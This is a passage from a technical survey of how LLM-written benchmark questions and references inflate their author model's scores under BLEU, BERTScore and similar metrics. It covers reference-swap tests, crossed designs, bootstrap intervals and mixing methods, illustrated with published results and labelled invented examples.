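Raw BERTScores are high even for unrelated texts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this comes from the geometry of the embeddings. To make the scores easier to read, they compute a baseline b for each language and network by averaging the scores of a million random pairs of web sentences. They then rescale each score F to (F − b)/(1 − b). For one German-to-English system they report 0.943 before rescaling and 0.664 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83.

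Krishnappa and colleagues also used RoBERTa-large, and their four models scored between 83.3 and 84.8 on the Reddit benchmark. If they used the standard layer, rescaling would change that range to about 1 to 10. Much of the "high semantic similarity" in that study may therefore be the baseline score that random pairs of English sentences get.

Rescaling multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, so it preserves the ranking but changes the ratios. This affects the bias formula given earlier, which divides a model's score by the panel average. Suppose A scores 0.86 and the panel averages 0.85, a ratio of 1.01. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 multiplies gaps by about six and changes the scores to 0.18 and 0.12, a ratio of 1.5. Anyone who uses the formula with BERTScore has to state whether the scores are raw or rescaled, and comparisons with BLEU need a different measure.

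A study of two Greek examination benchmarks shows how little BERTScore can separate strong models from weak ones. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, took questions from entrance exams for selective schools and for universities. They scored four models' free-text answers with BERTScore and with an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B. Over both exams, the models' average BERTScores ran from 64 to 71 percent, while the judge's averages ran from 31 to 84. These are the results for the university exam:

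| Model | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 30.8 |
| Krikri-8B (Llama adapted to Greek) | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9 | 75.5 |

BERTScore ranked Qwen3-32B last of the four models, while the judge ranked it first. One more point of BERTScore would have moved Qwen3-32B up to third, or Krikri-8B from third to second, but one point on the judge's scale would not have changed the ranking.

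One mathematics question asks how many sweets two children had before one gave some to the other. The correct answer is 6 and 21. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 and 15, the numbers after the gift. This answer got zero from the judge but scored 0.70 on BERTScore, above the model's average of 0.66 for mathematics in that exam. The reference includes 12 and 15 in its working, which may have raised the similarity.

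The judge also made mistakes. It gave the sweets answer the right mark but wrongly explained that 12 and 15 met none of the conditions in the problem, and it sometimes gave a quarter of the marks for a wrong answer. The references were published exam solutions, not text written by one of the models being tested, so the study is evidence of BERTScore's narrow range but not of self-preference.

### Comparing gains across metrics

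BERTScore and BLEU have such different ranges that a gain of one point on BERTScore can matter more than a gain of four on BLEU. Dividing each gain by a standard deviation, either of the models' average scores or of the scores on single questions, makes the gains comparable. In this invented example, A's score rises when references it wrote replace neutral ones.

| | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
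| A's gain, in points | 4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation between models | 5 | 1 |
| Gain divided by it | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation between questions | 10 | 4 |
| Gain divided by it | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The spread between models is the better guide to whether the gain could change a ranking, and by that measure A's BERTScore gain is the larger one. Comparing the gain with the spread between questions shows how many questions a team needs to detect it. Both spreads should come from the run with neutral references, since A's inflated score could widen the gap between models. With only a handful of models, the spread between them is a rough estimate. For the Greek university exam, the standard deviation between models was 1.3 points on BERTScore and 20.7 on the judge's scale, so one point was about 0.8 of a standard deviation on BERTScore and 0.05 with the judge.

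In Krishnappa and colleagues' results, BERTScore shrank the difference between the models, but far less than the raw points suggest. Mistral-7B beat Gemma-2-9B by 10.8 points on ROUGE-1 and by 1.5 points on BERTScore, so its lead was seven times as large on ROUGE-1. Measured in standard deviations across questions, the leads were 1.50 and 0.91, which makes the ROUGE-1 lead only 1.6 times as large.

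The most direct way to measure how much a model gains from writing the references would be to score the same answers with BERTScore against references by several models, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, though their scorer uses n-grams and keywords instead of BERTScore. Models from nine families wrote 18,274 references for 50 questions in Khmer. When the team replaced the references from a model's own family, that model's score fell by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, while the scores of comparison models changed by less than 0.01.

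The Khmer score is the average of three parts, and the keyword part doesn't depend on the references, so the two n-gram parts must have fallen by about 0.045 to 0.075 on average. The effect would probably be larger with one reference per question, because here each model family supplied only some of the references, which averaged 365 per question. The models' ranking hardly changed between sets of references, with a correlation of at least 0.95. BERTScore would probably reduce the raw gain, because it gives credit for synonyms, but it would also reduce the gaps between models. The Khmer result therefore doesn't show that a BERTScore ranking would be equally stable.

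### When the network inside the metric favours its own text

A metric that contains a language model can also favour text written by that model, whoever wrote the references. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) found this in BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore. These metrics score a text by the probability that a language model, such as BART, T5 or GPT-2, assigns to its words. A model tends to write words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text has an advantage.

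Liu and colleagues used 20 versions of such metrics to score news summaries written by the same group of models. The metrics tended to give higher scores to summaries by their own underlying model, especially when they compared a summary with the article instead of a human-written reference. Length explains some of this pattern, because most versions of BARTScore and GPTScore also gave longer summaries higher scores, and the BART models wrote some of the longest.

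*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) explains why references limit this bias. A metric without references works from the same input as the models it scores, so it is in effect another text generator, and its own preferred output gets the top score by definition. In one example, a German sentence describes a man with a "Kater", which can mean a hangover or a cat. Prism-src, a metric that uses a translation model's probabilities, gave −0.4 to a translation in which the man has "one powerful cat" and −1.6 to the correct one, although higher scores should mean better translations.

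This bias seldom applies to BERTScore because the networks it uses, such as BERT and RoBERTa, don't normally write answers and so are rarely candidates. BERTScore also measures how close an answer is to the reference, not how probable the answer is, so an answer gets a top score by copying the reference. Liu and colleagues did not test BERTScore, and Deutsch and colleagues class it as a reference-based metric. The risk would return in some form if a team replaced RoBERTa with a network from a candidate's own family, since that network might represent text from that family differently from other text. Rescoring the same answers with an unrelated network would show whether the choice of network affects the ranking.

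## Detecting and measuring the advantage in a table of scores

Readers of a benchmark usually see only a table of final scores, which can suggest that the author model has an advantage but can rarely confirm it. A team that has kept the models' answers can measure the advantage directly by scoring those answers against references from other authors.

### What a published table can show

The wording effect should help an author model more on metrics that count shared words than on metrics that compare meaning. Krishnappa and colleagues published enough scores on their Reddit benchmark to check this. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the reference summaries, and its closest rival was Mistral-7B. The last column of this table gives Llama's lead in standard deviations across questions.

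| Metric | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 7.58 | 6.17 | +0.26 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.62 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 18.81 | 19.97 | −0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 11.54 | 13.16 | −0.32 |
| BERTScore | 84.03 | 84.83 | −0.50 |

Llama leads only on BLEU-1, which does not quite fit the wording effect. ROUGE-1 also counts single words, and Mistral leads on it. BLEU-4 also counts runs of up to four words, so it should reward repeated phrasing more than BLEU-1 does, yet the two models are almost level on it.

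Answer length explains the BLEU-1 lead better. BLEU has a brevity penalty and ROUGE doesn't, and Llama's summaries are much longer than the answers, which had a limit of 50 words. For the question about what makes people lose respect for someone, the reference has 71 words and Mistral's answer has 19. With that reference, the penalty reduces the score of a 19-word answer to 6 percent of its unpenalized value, and that of a 30-word answer to 25 percent.

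*RECOM*, the later paper on this dataset, used the same limit, and Llama's answers averaged 32.8 words to Mistral's 27.3. If the answers in the first study were similar in length and the references were longer than about 34 words, the penalty alone would be enough to give Llama its 23 percent lead. Gemma-2-9B's scores also suggest that the penalty dominates BLEU-1 here, because Llama scored twice as high as Gemma on ROUGE-1 but 13 times as high on BLEU-1.

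The results show one trace of Llama's own wording. Its best-matching answer scored 69.3 on BLEU-4, while no other model's answer scored above 14.1. Its highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores are both 86.7, so at least one answer must repeat most of its reference's words in the same order. Such near-copies are too rare among 11,515 questions to move the average much. But they are easy to count, and a benchmark needs closer examination if only the model that wrote it produces them.

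Neither the pattern that all four models share nor the team's review of a random tenth of the answers can show whether Llama gained. The review could find mistakes, but it didn't change the wording of the references.

*RECOM* replaced Llama's summaries with the replies that people had posted, and Llama's BLEU-1 lead over Mistral shrank from 0.26 standard deviations to 0.05 (22.04 against 21.67). On ROUGE, however, Llama gained on Mistral. It drew level on ROUGE-1 and cut Mistral's lead on ROUGE-L from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.09. The BLEU-1 change alone looks like the loss of an author's advantage, but if Llama had gained from its own wording, it should have lost ground on ROUGE too.

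Too much changed between the two papers for a firm conclusion. The replies in the later paper average 19 words, so the brevity penalty matters much less. Each answer also gets its best score over all the replies to its question, typically 14, which tends to compress the differences between models. The answers are newly generated as well.

*RECOM* offers a way to check for the effect of length in any table with item-level scores. It pooled the scores of all five models, fitted one regression line of score on answer length, and compared the models on the residuals. The largest gap between two models on BERTScore precision fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09. Fitting a separate line for each model would not work, because each line would absorb that model's average and remove every difference between models. The pooled correction can also remove some of the bias itself, if the model that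 wrote the benchmark gains partly because its answers are as long as its references.

Comparing metrics has a deeper weakness when all of them use the same references. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) cites an observation that references made by correcting a system's output seem to inflate BLEU but not COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings. In that case, comparing the two would reveal the inflation. *StalePO* is a counterexample. It scored several versions of GPT-OSS 120B against human-corrected translations from an older system. It also used an LLM judge from another developer to check each translation for seven kinds of fault without seeing the reference.

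| Version of the model | BLEU | COMET | Change in share with no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4 | 83.6 | – |
| Trained to imitate the corrected texts | 45.8 | 83.7 | +1.8 points |
| Trained to avoid the faults in them | 36.4 | 82.9 | +14.9 points |

BLEU and COMET both ranked the best version last, even though professional translators confirmed its improvement on 2,000 passages, with a gain of 13.8 points. So if BLEU and BERTScore both rank an author model first, that doesn't rule out bias. At least one measure in the table must not depend on the author model's references. Published tables that allow this check seem to be rare.

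### Changing the references and nothing else

A stronger test keeps the questions and the candidates' answers fixed and changes only the references. Any change in a score must then come from the references. The test also takes little work, because nobody has to run the candidates again.

In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) used this design on a benchmark for finding names, phone numbers and other personal information in customer-service messages in six languages. Two people had labelled each message independently. When they disagreed and nobody resolved the disagreement, the software kept the first person's labels 98.7 percent of the time. Much of the official answer key therefore came from the first annotator, although no document mentioned this.

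The team scored each annotator's labels as if they were a model's output, against both the official key and a new key by an independent expert, on the 2,628 messages that had both keys. The metric is F1 over exactly matching labels.

| | Official key | Expert's key | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 91.6 | 86.7 | −4.95 |
| Second annotator | 88.8 | 86.8 | −2.00 |
| First annotator's lead | +2.8 | −0.1 | −2.95 |

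Both scores fell, so the official key was easier for everyone to match. The first annotator's score fell by about three points more, and that difference is the best estimate of the advantage from authorship. The study involved people and exact matching, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to BLEU, but the method does.

The replacement references have to come from a person or model that doesn't share the original author's habits. In Swedish, the expert's key happened to agree with the first annotator more often than with the second, and the first annotator's score hardly changed. A team that replaces one GPT model's references with another's could also see little change, even if the original references gave the first model an advantage.

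Some benchmarks do pass the test. *SciCoQA* (2026) asks models to find places where a scientific paper and its code disagree. It has two descriptions for 80 of these discrepancies, one written by a GPT model and one by a Gemini model, and it scored 22 models against each set. On average the scores differed by 0.2 percentage points, and no model's score changed by more than 3.7 points, or about three discrepancies. Nine models scored higher with the GPT descriptions, eight scored higher with the Gemini ones, and five scored the same with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.3 points higher with Gemini's descriptions, or one discrepancy. The score counts how many discrepancies a model finds, so familiar wording can do little to change it.

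### Nine authors in one pool

Loem and colleagues, who built the Khmer benchmark described earlier, made the most detailed measurement for a metric that does depend on wording. A native speaker wrote the benchmark's 50 questions, on subjects from the Cambodian school curriculum, so no model had an advantage from writing them. Nine models wrote 29,321 reference answers, which filters for format, duplicates, length and keywords cut to 18,274. The team then tested 19 models, including those nine, ten times on each question.

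Its scorer is not BLEU. It averages three parts:

- Fluency takes every run of one to ten characters in an answer (strictly, clusters of a consonant with its vowels and marks) and adds up the shares of references that contain each run.
- Truthfulness is roughly the proportion of the answer covered by three-character runs that occur in at least 2 percent of the references. Despite its name, it checks no facts.
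- Helpfulness depends on handwritten keyword rules and ignores the references. Most keywords are compulsory, and an answer that lacks one of them gets zero for this part.

BLEU would give full credit for a phrase that occurs in only one reference. Fluency gives credit in proportion to how many references contain the phrase, so phrases peculiar to one author add little to the score unless that author wrote a large share of the references.

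The official ranking leaves out a model's own references when scoring that model. Loem and colleagues also published the scores with those references included. The difference between the two is what each author gains:

| Author model | Without own references | With own references | Gain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.846 | 0.887 | 0.041 | 3 → 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.025 | 5 → 4 |
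| Claude Opus 5 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.044 | 6 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.725 | 0.747 | 0.022 | 9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.017 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.671 | 0.685 | 0.014 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.026 | 13 → 12 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.022 | 14 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.547 | 0.576 | 0.029 | 15 |

All nine models that wrote references score higher, by 0.027 on average, and the other ten score the same. Eight of the 19 models change rank. At the top, three of the reference writers overtake newer models from their own families that wrote no references: Gemini 3.8 Flash passes Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5 passes Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol passes GPT-6 Sol.

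The ranking that excludes each model's own references isn't neutral either. It removes Gemini 3.8 Flash's references when scoring Gemini 3.8 Flash but keeps them when scoring Gemini 4 Argon, which probably writes in a similar way. This seems to matter, because when the team replaced one family's references, scores fell for both the model that had written them and its relatives, most of all for GPT, Gemini and Claude. The true order of the older and newer models may therefore lie between the two rankings. Human ratings can't settle the order, because the native speaker rated only models that had written no references.

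These gains come from a pool in which each author wrote only 9 to 13 percent of the references. A rough calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests how much more a sole author might gain. Its score rose by 0.041, so its three parts rose by 0.123 in total. Helpfulness can't change, and Truthfulness was already 0.92 and can't exceed 1, so Fluency must have contributed between 0.04 and 0.12 of the rise. Gemini's own references have about 13 percent of the weight in Fluency, so its answers must match them better than they match other models' references by 0.3 to 0.9. Relative to its Fluency score of 0.92, that is between a third better and twice as well.

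If Gemini had written every reference, all of that difference would count instead of 13 percent of it. The calculation leaves out a rescaling step that sets the Fluency of the reference set itself to 1. One model's references resemble each other closely, so in a single-author benchmark this step would lower every candidate's Fluency. Some of Gemini's advantage would then appear as lower scores for its rivals. The calculation also gives no exact figure for BLEU, which has no keyword part to dilute the effect.

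### How a ranking can stay stable while the author gains

The original Japanese version of this benchmark seems to contradict the Khmer result. In *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025) had three Japanese models write the references, then scored the candidates using references from one model at a time. The correlation was above 0.999, and the team concluded that the reference set doesn't depend much on any single model.

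A correlation describes the whole table, though, and an author's gain affects one row. Suppose n models have scores with a standard deviation of σ, and one of them gains g while the others stay the same. The correlation between the old and new scores is then approximately

$$r\approx 1-\frac{g^2}{2n\sigma^2}.$$

With 40 models, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a gain of 0.04, the correlation r is 0.9995. The model that wrote the benchmark could gain up to 0.056 before r fell below 0.999. A gain that large would have moved Gemini 3.8 Flash from third place to first in the Khmer table.

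The same thing happens with real data in the Khmer scores. The correlation between the scores with and without the models' own references is 0.998, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.97, yet all of the top six models change rank. The correlation is high because the scores range from 0.28 to 0.89 and the wide gaps between strong and weak models remain.

Agreement with people can hide the same problem. In the Khmer study, the benchmark's ranking of six models correlated at 0.94 with the native speaker's ranking. For pairs of answers to the same question, the benchmark agreed with the speaker 97.4 percent of the time when one answer came from a frontier model and the other from a small model, but only 59.8 percent of the time when both came from frontier models, where guessing would give 50. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that BLEU agrees better with human preferences when it has more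 model-written references, especially from stronger models. This supports using several references, but it doesn't show that the models that wrote them get fair scores.

The gain in the Japanese benchmark may have been small. Imajo and colleagues gave the models 20 example answers in the style of official documents and asked for answers of about 100 characters. They also deleted every reference that contained a five-character run found in no other reference. These steps would make different authors' references more alike. But the team did not report how much each author gained, so the correlation is the only evidence.

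The author models could also have had an advantage even though none of them came first. The three scored 0.75, 0.64 and 0.60, well below GPT-4o at 0.86 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.93. A gain of 0.05 could not have closed those gaps, but it could have changed the order of models with scores near the authors'.

### An estimate for any set of authors

To measure the gain properly, a team needs references by several authors for the same questions. It scores every candidate's stored answers against each author's references. In this invented example, three models each wrote a full set of references and answered the questions once. The numbers are BLEU scores.

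| Candidate | References by A | References by B | References by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 19 |
| B | 18 | 26 | 17 |
| C | 15 | 16 | 22 |

Each model comes first on its own references. A benchmark by any one of them would name its author as the best model.

The simplest measure of A's gain is its score on its own references minus its average score on the others', 30 − 19.5 = 10.5. But some reference sets are easier for every candidate to match, as short, plain ones may be. B and C average 16.5 on A's references and also 16.5 on each other's (B gets 17 on C's, and C gets 16 on B's). A's references are therefore no easier to match than the rest, and the whole 10.5 points count as gain.

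Write S(k; r) for the score of candidate k on references by author r, with the questions fixed. The general formula is

$$\text{gain}(A)=\Bigl[S(A;A)-\operatorname*{mean}_{r\ne A}S(A;r)\Bigr]-\Bigl[\operatorname*{mean}_{k\ne A}S(k;A)-\operatorname*{mean}_{\substack{k\ne A,\ r\ne A\\ r\ne k}}S(k;r)\Bigr].$$

The first bracket is the raw gain and the second is the generosity of A's references. The condition r ≠ k keeps the other authors' gains from their own references out of the comparison. For the three models the formula gives:

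| Author | Score on own references | Mean on others' references | Raw gain | Generosity | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| B | 26 | 17.5 | 8.5 | +1 | 7.5 |
| C | 22 | 15.5 | 6.5 | −1 | 7.5 |

The same table also shows which model is best when each pair is compared on the third model's references. A beats B by 19 to 17 on C's references, A beats C by 20 to 16 on B's, and B beats C by 18 to 15 on A's. So A ranks first, even though it also gains the most from its own references. These leads are only 2 to 4 points, much smaller than the gains from writing the references, which is why each model can rank first on its own references.

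The formula assumes that a generous reference set adds the same number of points to every score. For BLEU, an equal percentage increase may be more realistic, because the brevity penalty multiplies the score. Applying the formula to the logarithms of the scores gives gains of 54 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 50 percent for C. B and C gain the same number of points, but C's percentage gain is larger because its scores are lower. If the two versions lead to different conclusions, it is best to report both. Zero has no logarithm, so the percentage version suits averages over a whole test rather than single answers. For BERTScore, the version in points is safer, because rescaling changes the percentages.

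The two gains cannot be separated when the two authors are the only candidates. A's lead over B is 12 points on A's references and −6 on B's, so authorship shifts the lead by 18 points. That is the sum of A's 10.5 and B's 7.5, but the four scores alone are not enough to divide it. A third candidate that wrote neither set solves the problem, because its scores show how easy it is to score well on each set. References written by people also solve it, since no candidate gains from having written them. Kulshreshtha and colleagues' estimate of 2.95 points likewise compares the two annotators' scores on the official key with their scores on a key that neither of them wrote.

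The other candidates shouldn't be models related to the author, because a shared style raises their scores on the author's references and makes the author look less biased than it is. Suppose C in the example is a fine-tuned version of A, and 5 of the 15 points it scores on A's references come from the style it shares with A. Without those points, C would score 10, the generosity of A's references would be −2.5 instead of 0, and A's gain would be 13 instead of 10.5.

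The models writing the references also need the same instructions, source text and length limit. If A writes 70 words and B writes 20, candidates that give long answers will do better on A's references because of length, not style. The formula corrects for a set of references that is harder for every candidate, but not for a set whose length suits one candidate.

The net gain combines the wording effect and the shared-error effect. A team can estimate them separately by having experts mark the wrong references, then repeating the calculation on the questions where every author's reference is correct. The remaining gain comes from wording. The estimate excludes the question effect because the questions don't change, so that effect needs a separate test.

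### How certain the estimate is

A gain of 10.5 points from 50 questions may be partly luck. The usual way to estimate how much is the bootstrap. The team randomly draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and computes the gain on this new set. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Kulshreshtha and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions and drew questions separately within each language.

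Every cell of the table has to use the same draw of questions. A hard question lowers all the scores together, and most of that effect cancels out in the formula only if the question is in every cell. With separate draws, the interval would be much too wide. For BLEU scores pooled over the whole test, the team should store each question's matches and lengths, add them up for the drawn questions, and compute BLEU from the totals.

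The interval has to be for the gain itself. Kulshreshtha and colleagues explain why it isn't enough to find that the author's lead is statistically significant on its own references and not on the others'. In Hindi, the first annotator led by 3.97 points on the official key (interval 0.65 to 7.14) and trailed by 1.30 on the expert's key (interval −4.39 to 1.55). The second interval includes small leads, so the difference in significance alone doesn't show that the key mattered. The interval for the 5.27-point shift does show this, because it runs from 2.64 to 8.05 and excludes zero.

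More questions give a more precise estimate of A's gain. Suppose A's per-question gain has a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 questions, the standard error is 2.5 and the interval around 10.5 runs from 5.6 to 15.4. This shows that A gains something, but not that it gains more than B's 7.5. With 400 questions, the interval is about 8 to 13.

Models also give different answers each time, and the references would differ if they were generated again. With one answer and one reference per question, the bootstrap already includes most of this randomness, because each question has its own draw. Repeated sampling reduces it. The Khmer study averaged over ten answers per question and, when it replaced a family's references, over up to 20 random selections of references. Imajo and colleagues used 100 answers per question for the models they ran themselves but only three for those they had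 to pay for.

Repeated answers help less than new questions. Suppose 400 of the example's variance of 625 (25 squared) comes from differences between questions and 225 from randomness in the answers and references. Generating the answers and references five times independently would cut the second part to 45 and the standard error with 100 questions from 2.5 to 2.1. The same effort on 500 questions, with one repetition each, would cut it to 1.1. Repetition makes more sense when questions are expensive, for instance when experts have to write them.

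Resampling does not account for choices that stay the same throughout. If the team used one prompt and one temperature for all the references, the interval applies only to that prompt and temperature. It also applies only to the authors in the table. A different third model might be closer to A in style, and A's gain would then look smaller.

A team that tests many authors, metrics and languages will find some gains by chance. Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran 14 tests and applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The overall shift and the shifts in Hindi and Portuguese remained significant after the correction. The 3.5-point shift in Swedish was no longer significant, although its uncorrected interval excluded zero.

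## Separating the effect of the questions from that of the references

To measure both effects, a team has to vary the author of the questions separately from the author of the references. Scoring the same answers against new references cannot measure the effect of the questions, because the questions still come from the same model.

### A crossed design

A crossed design has four versions of the test, one for each combination of question author and reference author. H is again an independent author. The BLEU scores in this example are invented.

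| Questions by | References by | A's score | Rivals' average | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| H | A | 29 | 18 | 11 |
| A | H | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| A | A | 36 | 20 | 16 |

A's lead on merit is one point. Changing only the references adds 10 points to it, and changing only the questions adds 3. Changing both adds 15, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate effects. That could happen if A's own questions prompt it to repeat the phrases in its references.

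A team that had only A's questions would see A's lead fall from 16 points to 4 when it replaced the references. It might then conclude that A's true lead is 4 points, although 3 of those points come from the questions.

Write L(q, r) for A's lead over its rivals on questions by q and references by r. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{question effect}&=L(A,H)-L(H,H)\\ \text{reference effect}&=L(H,A)-L(H,H)\\ \text{interaction}&=L(A,A)-L(A,H)-L(H,A)+L(H,H)\end{aligned}$$

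and the three add up to the whole bias, L(A, A) − L(H, H). The reference effect combines the wording effect and the shared-error effect, as in the reference-swap test.

New questions take more work than new references, because every candidate has to answer them. The comparison is also less precise, because two separate sets of questions vary independently, while most differences in difficulty cancel out when the questions stay the same. Suppose A's lead has a standard deviation of 30 points between questions. With 400 questions in each set, the standard error of the question effect is 2.1 points, which is too large to detect an effect of 3 points. Reducing it to 1.5 takes about 800 questions in each set. If both question writers use the same source passages, the team can compare results passage by passage and may need fewer questions.

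### Wrong labels, topics and style

Yuan and colleagues came closest to a crossed design, using multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a distilled DeepSeek model each wrote one test in mathematics and one in language understanding. All seven models took every test, as well as the human-made benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro. The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, calculated with the formula given earlier, which uses each model's ratio to the panel average.

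The panel consisted of the same seven models, so their ratios on any one test average exactly 1, and the human test cancels out of the average bias. The test leaks mentioned earlier, which probably affected two of the models in mathematics and four in language understanding, therefore distort the figures for single models but not the average. Differences in ability can't explain the average either, because on every test the strong models' ratios above 1 balance the weak models' ratios below 1. A figure of 0.103 means that models scored on average 10.3 percent above the panel average on their own tests. That panel average includes the inflated score of the model that wrote the test, so the gain over the other six models is closer to 12 percent.

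To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues started from a human test and changed one thing at a time.

| Component | What the model supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The stored answers to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | The questions, which o3-mini rewords and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | A rewording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
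| Sum, before rounding | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Measured bias | | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three components sum to more than the total bias, by a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. They need not add up to the total, because the effects can overlap and the models may mislabel human questions more often than their own. The paper attributes 67 percent of the bias in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding to wrong labels, but these are shares of the components' sum, not of the total bias. The order of the components by size is more reliable than their exact shares.

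Another weakness of the question-domain figure is that it relies on annotations by OpenAI's o3-mini, because human annotation would have cost too much. Two of the seven author models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also from OpenAI. If they repeat o3-mini's mistakes, their question-domain figures partly reflect those shared errors.

Wrong labels correspond to the shared-error effect, and the other two components correspond to the question effect. None of the three covers the wording effect, so the small style component doesn't measure how much an author model gains under BLEU when its answers share phrases with its references. That gain could be larger than all three components.

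### What mixing authors achieves

Yuan and colleagues' correction method, Silencer, makes three repairs to the questions and then mixes the tests:

- Each model lists the topics and other features that its questions should cover. Every model then receives all the lists and merges them before it writes, so that the models' tests cover similar ground.
- A randomly chosen model rewords each question.
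- All the models answer each question, and the author reviews their answers and reasoning before it settles on the label.
- The final test takes questions from every model's test, but more from some than from others. The weights start out equal. The program computes each model's weighted average result over all the tests, then gives more weight to tests whose results correlate well with that average. It repeats this until the weights settle.

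Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the average bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation with human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30 percent more tokens.

Most of the reduction in bias comes from mixing the tests. In mathematics, the three repairs together cut the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the tests in equal shares cut it to 0.022, and the weights cut it to 0.014. By o3-mini's count, label accuracy rose only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent, so the repairs left most of the wrong labels in place.

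Mixing seems to dilute the bias rather than remove it. Suppose each of T authors gains g on its own questions and writes an equal share of the test. Its gain on the whole test is then g/T. In these experiments the panel was a random selection from 16 models that included the authors, so on average a fraction T/16 of the panel had the same gain. The measured bias should be about

$$\frac{g}{T}\left(1-\frac{T}{16}\right).$$

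The bias of 0.100 with a single author implies that g is 0.107. The formula then predicts the results for equal mixing almost exactly:

| Number of authors | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted bias | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Measured bias | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

If this explanation is right, each of seven authors still gains about 0.015 (0.107/7) over a model that wrote no questions, which is nearly twice the measured bias. A mixed test therefore compares its authors with each other more fairly than it compares them with outside models.

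The weights reduce the bias further, to 0.005 with seven authors, but they rely on the majority being right, because a test that disagrees with the others by being more accurate also loses weight. The team tried Silencer only on tests scored by accuracy, so its results don't show how much the method would reduce the wording effect in a benchmark scored with BLEU.

### Translation tests without references

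Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the questions by using no references. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per translation direction, and all three models translated every text. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo (spoken in Kenya and Tanzania) and Kurdish. MetricX scored the translations against the source texts in one condition, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations in another.

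The team converted the scores for each text into ranks, because MetricX and the models' grades use different scales. Let θ(A; B) be model A's average rank on the benchmark by model B, where 1 is best. With M models,

$$\text{bias}(A)=\theta(A;A)-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\theta(A;B).$$

A negative value means A ranks better on its own benchmark than on the others'. When each model both wrote and graded, Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own benchmark, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT-4.1's. The mean of the last two is 1.673, so Claude's bias was 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550, or about half a place.

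| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writing the texts and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The top row of the table is evidence that the questions contribute to the bias, since MetricX is unrelated to the three models and there was no reference to match. Grading made the bias significantly larger for all three models, but the increase was small for GPT-4.1 and accounted for most of the total bias for Claude.

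As noted earlier, the texts were easier to translate when the model also wrote an English reference, especially Gemini's. But the bias did not depend on this. In Bemba, with each model also grading, these were the results:

| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts and references written together | −0.591 | −0.202 | −0.617 |
| Texts only | −0.515 | −0.253 | −0.763 |

The self-preference bias of GPT-4.1 and Claude was slightly larger when they wrote no references. Gemini's bias hardly changed, although its texts had become far easier to translate. The easier texts apparently helped the other models about as much as they helped Gemini.

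Xu and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the narrow range of phrasing described earlier, and a model may also translate such phrasing better when it is its own. To test this explanation, they compared the 50 texts that most resembled the same model's other texts with the 50 most varied, in Aymara and Bemba.

| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, most repetitive texts | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
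| Writing only, most varied texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writing and grading, most repetitive texts | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Writing and grading, most varied texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

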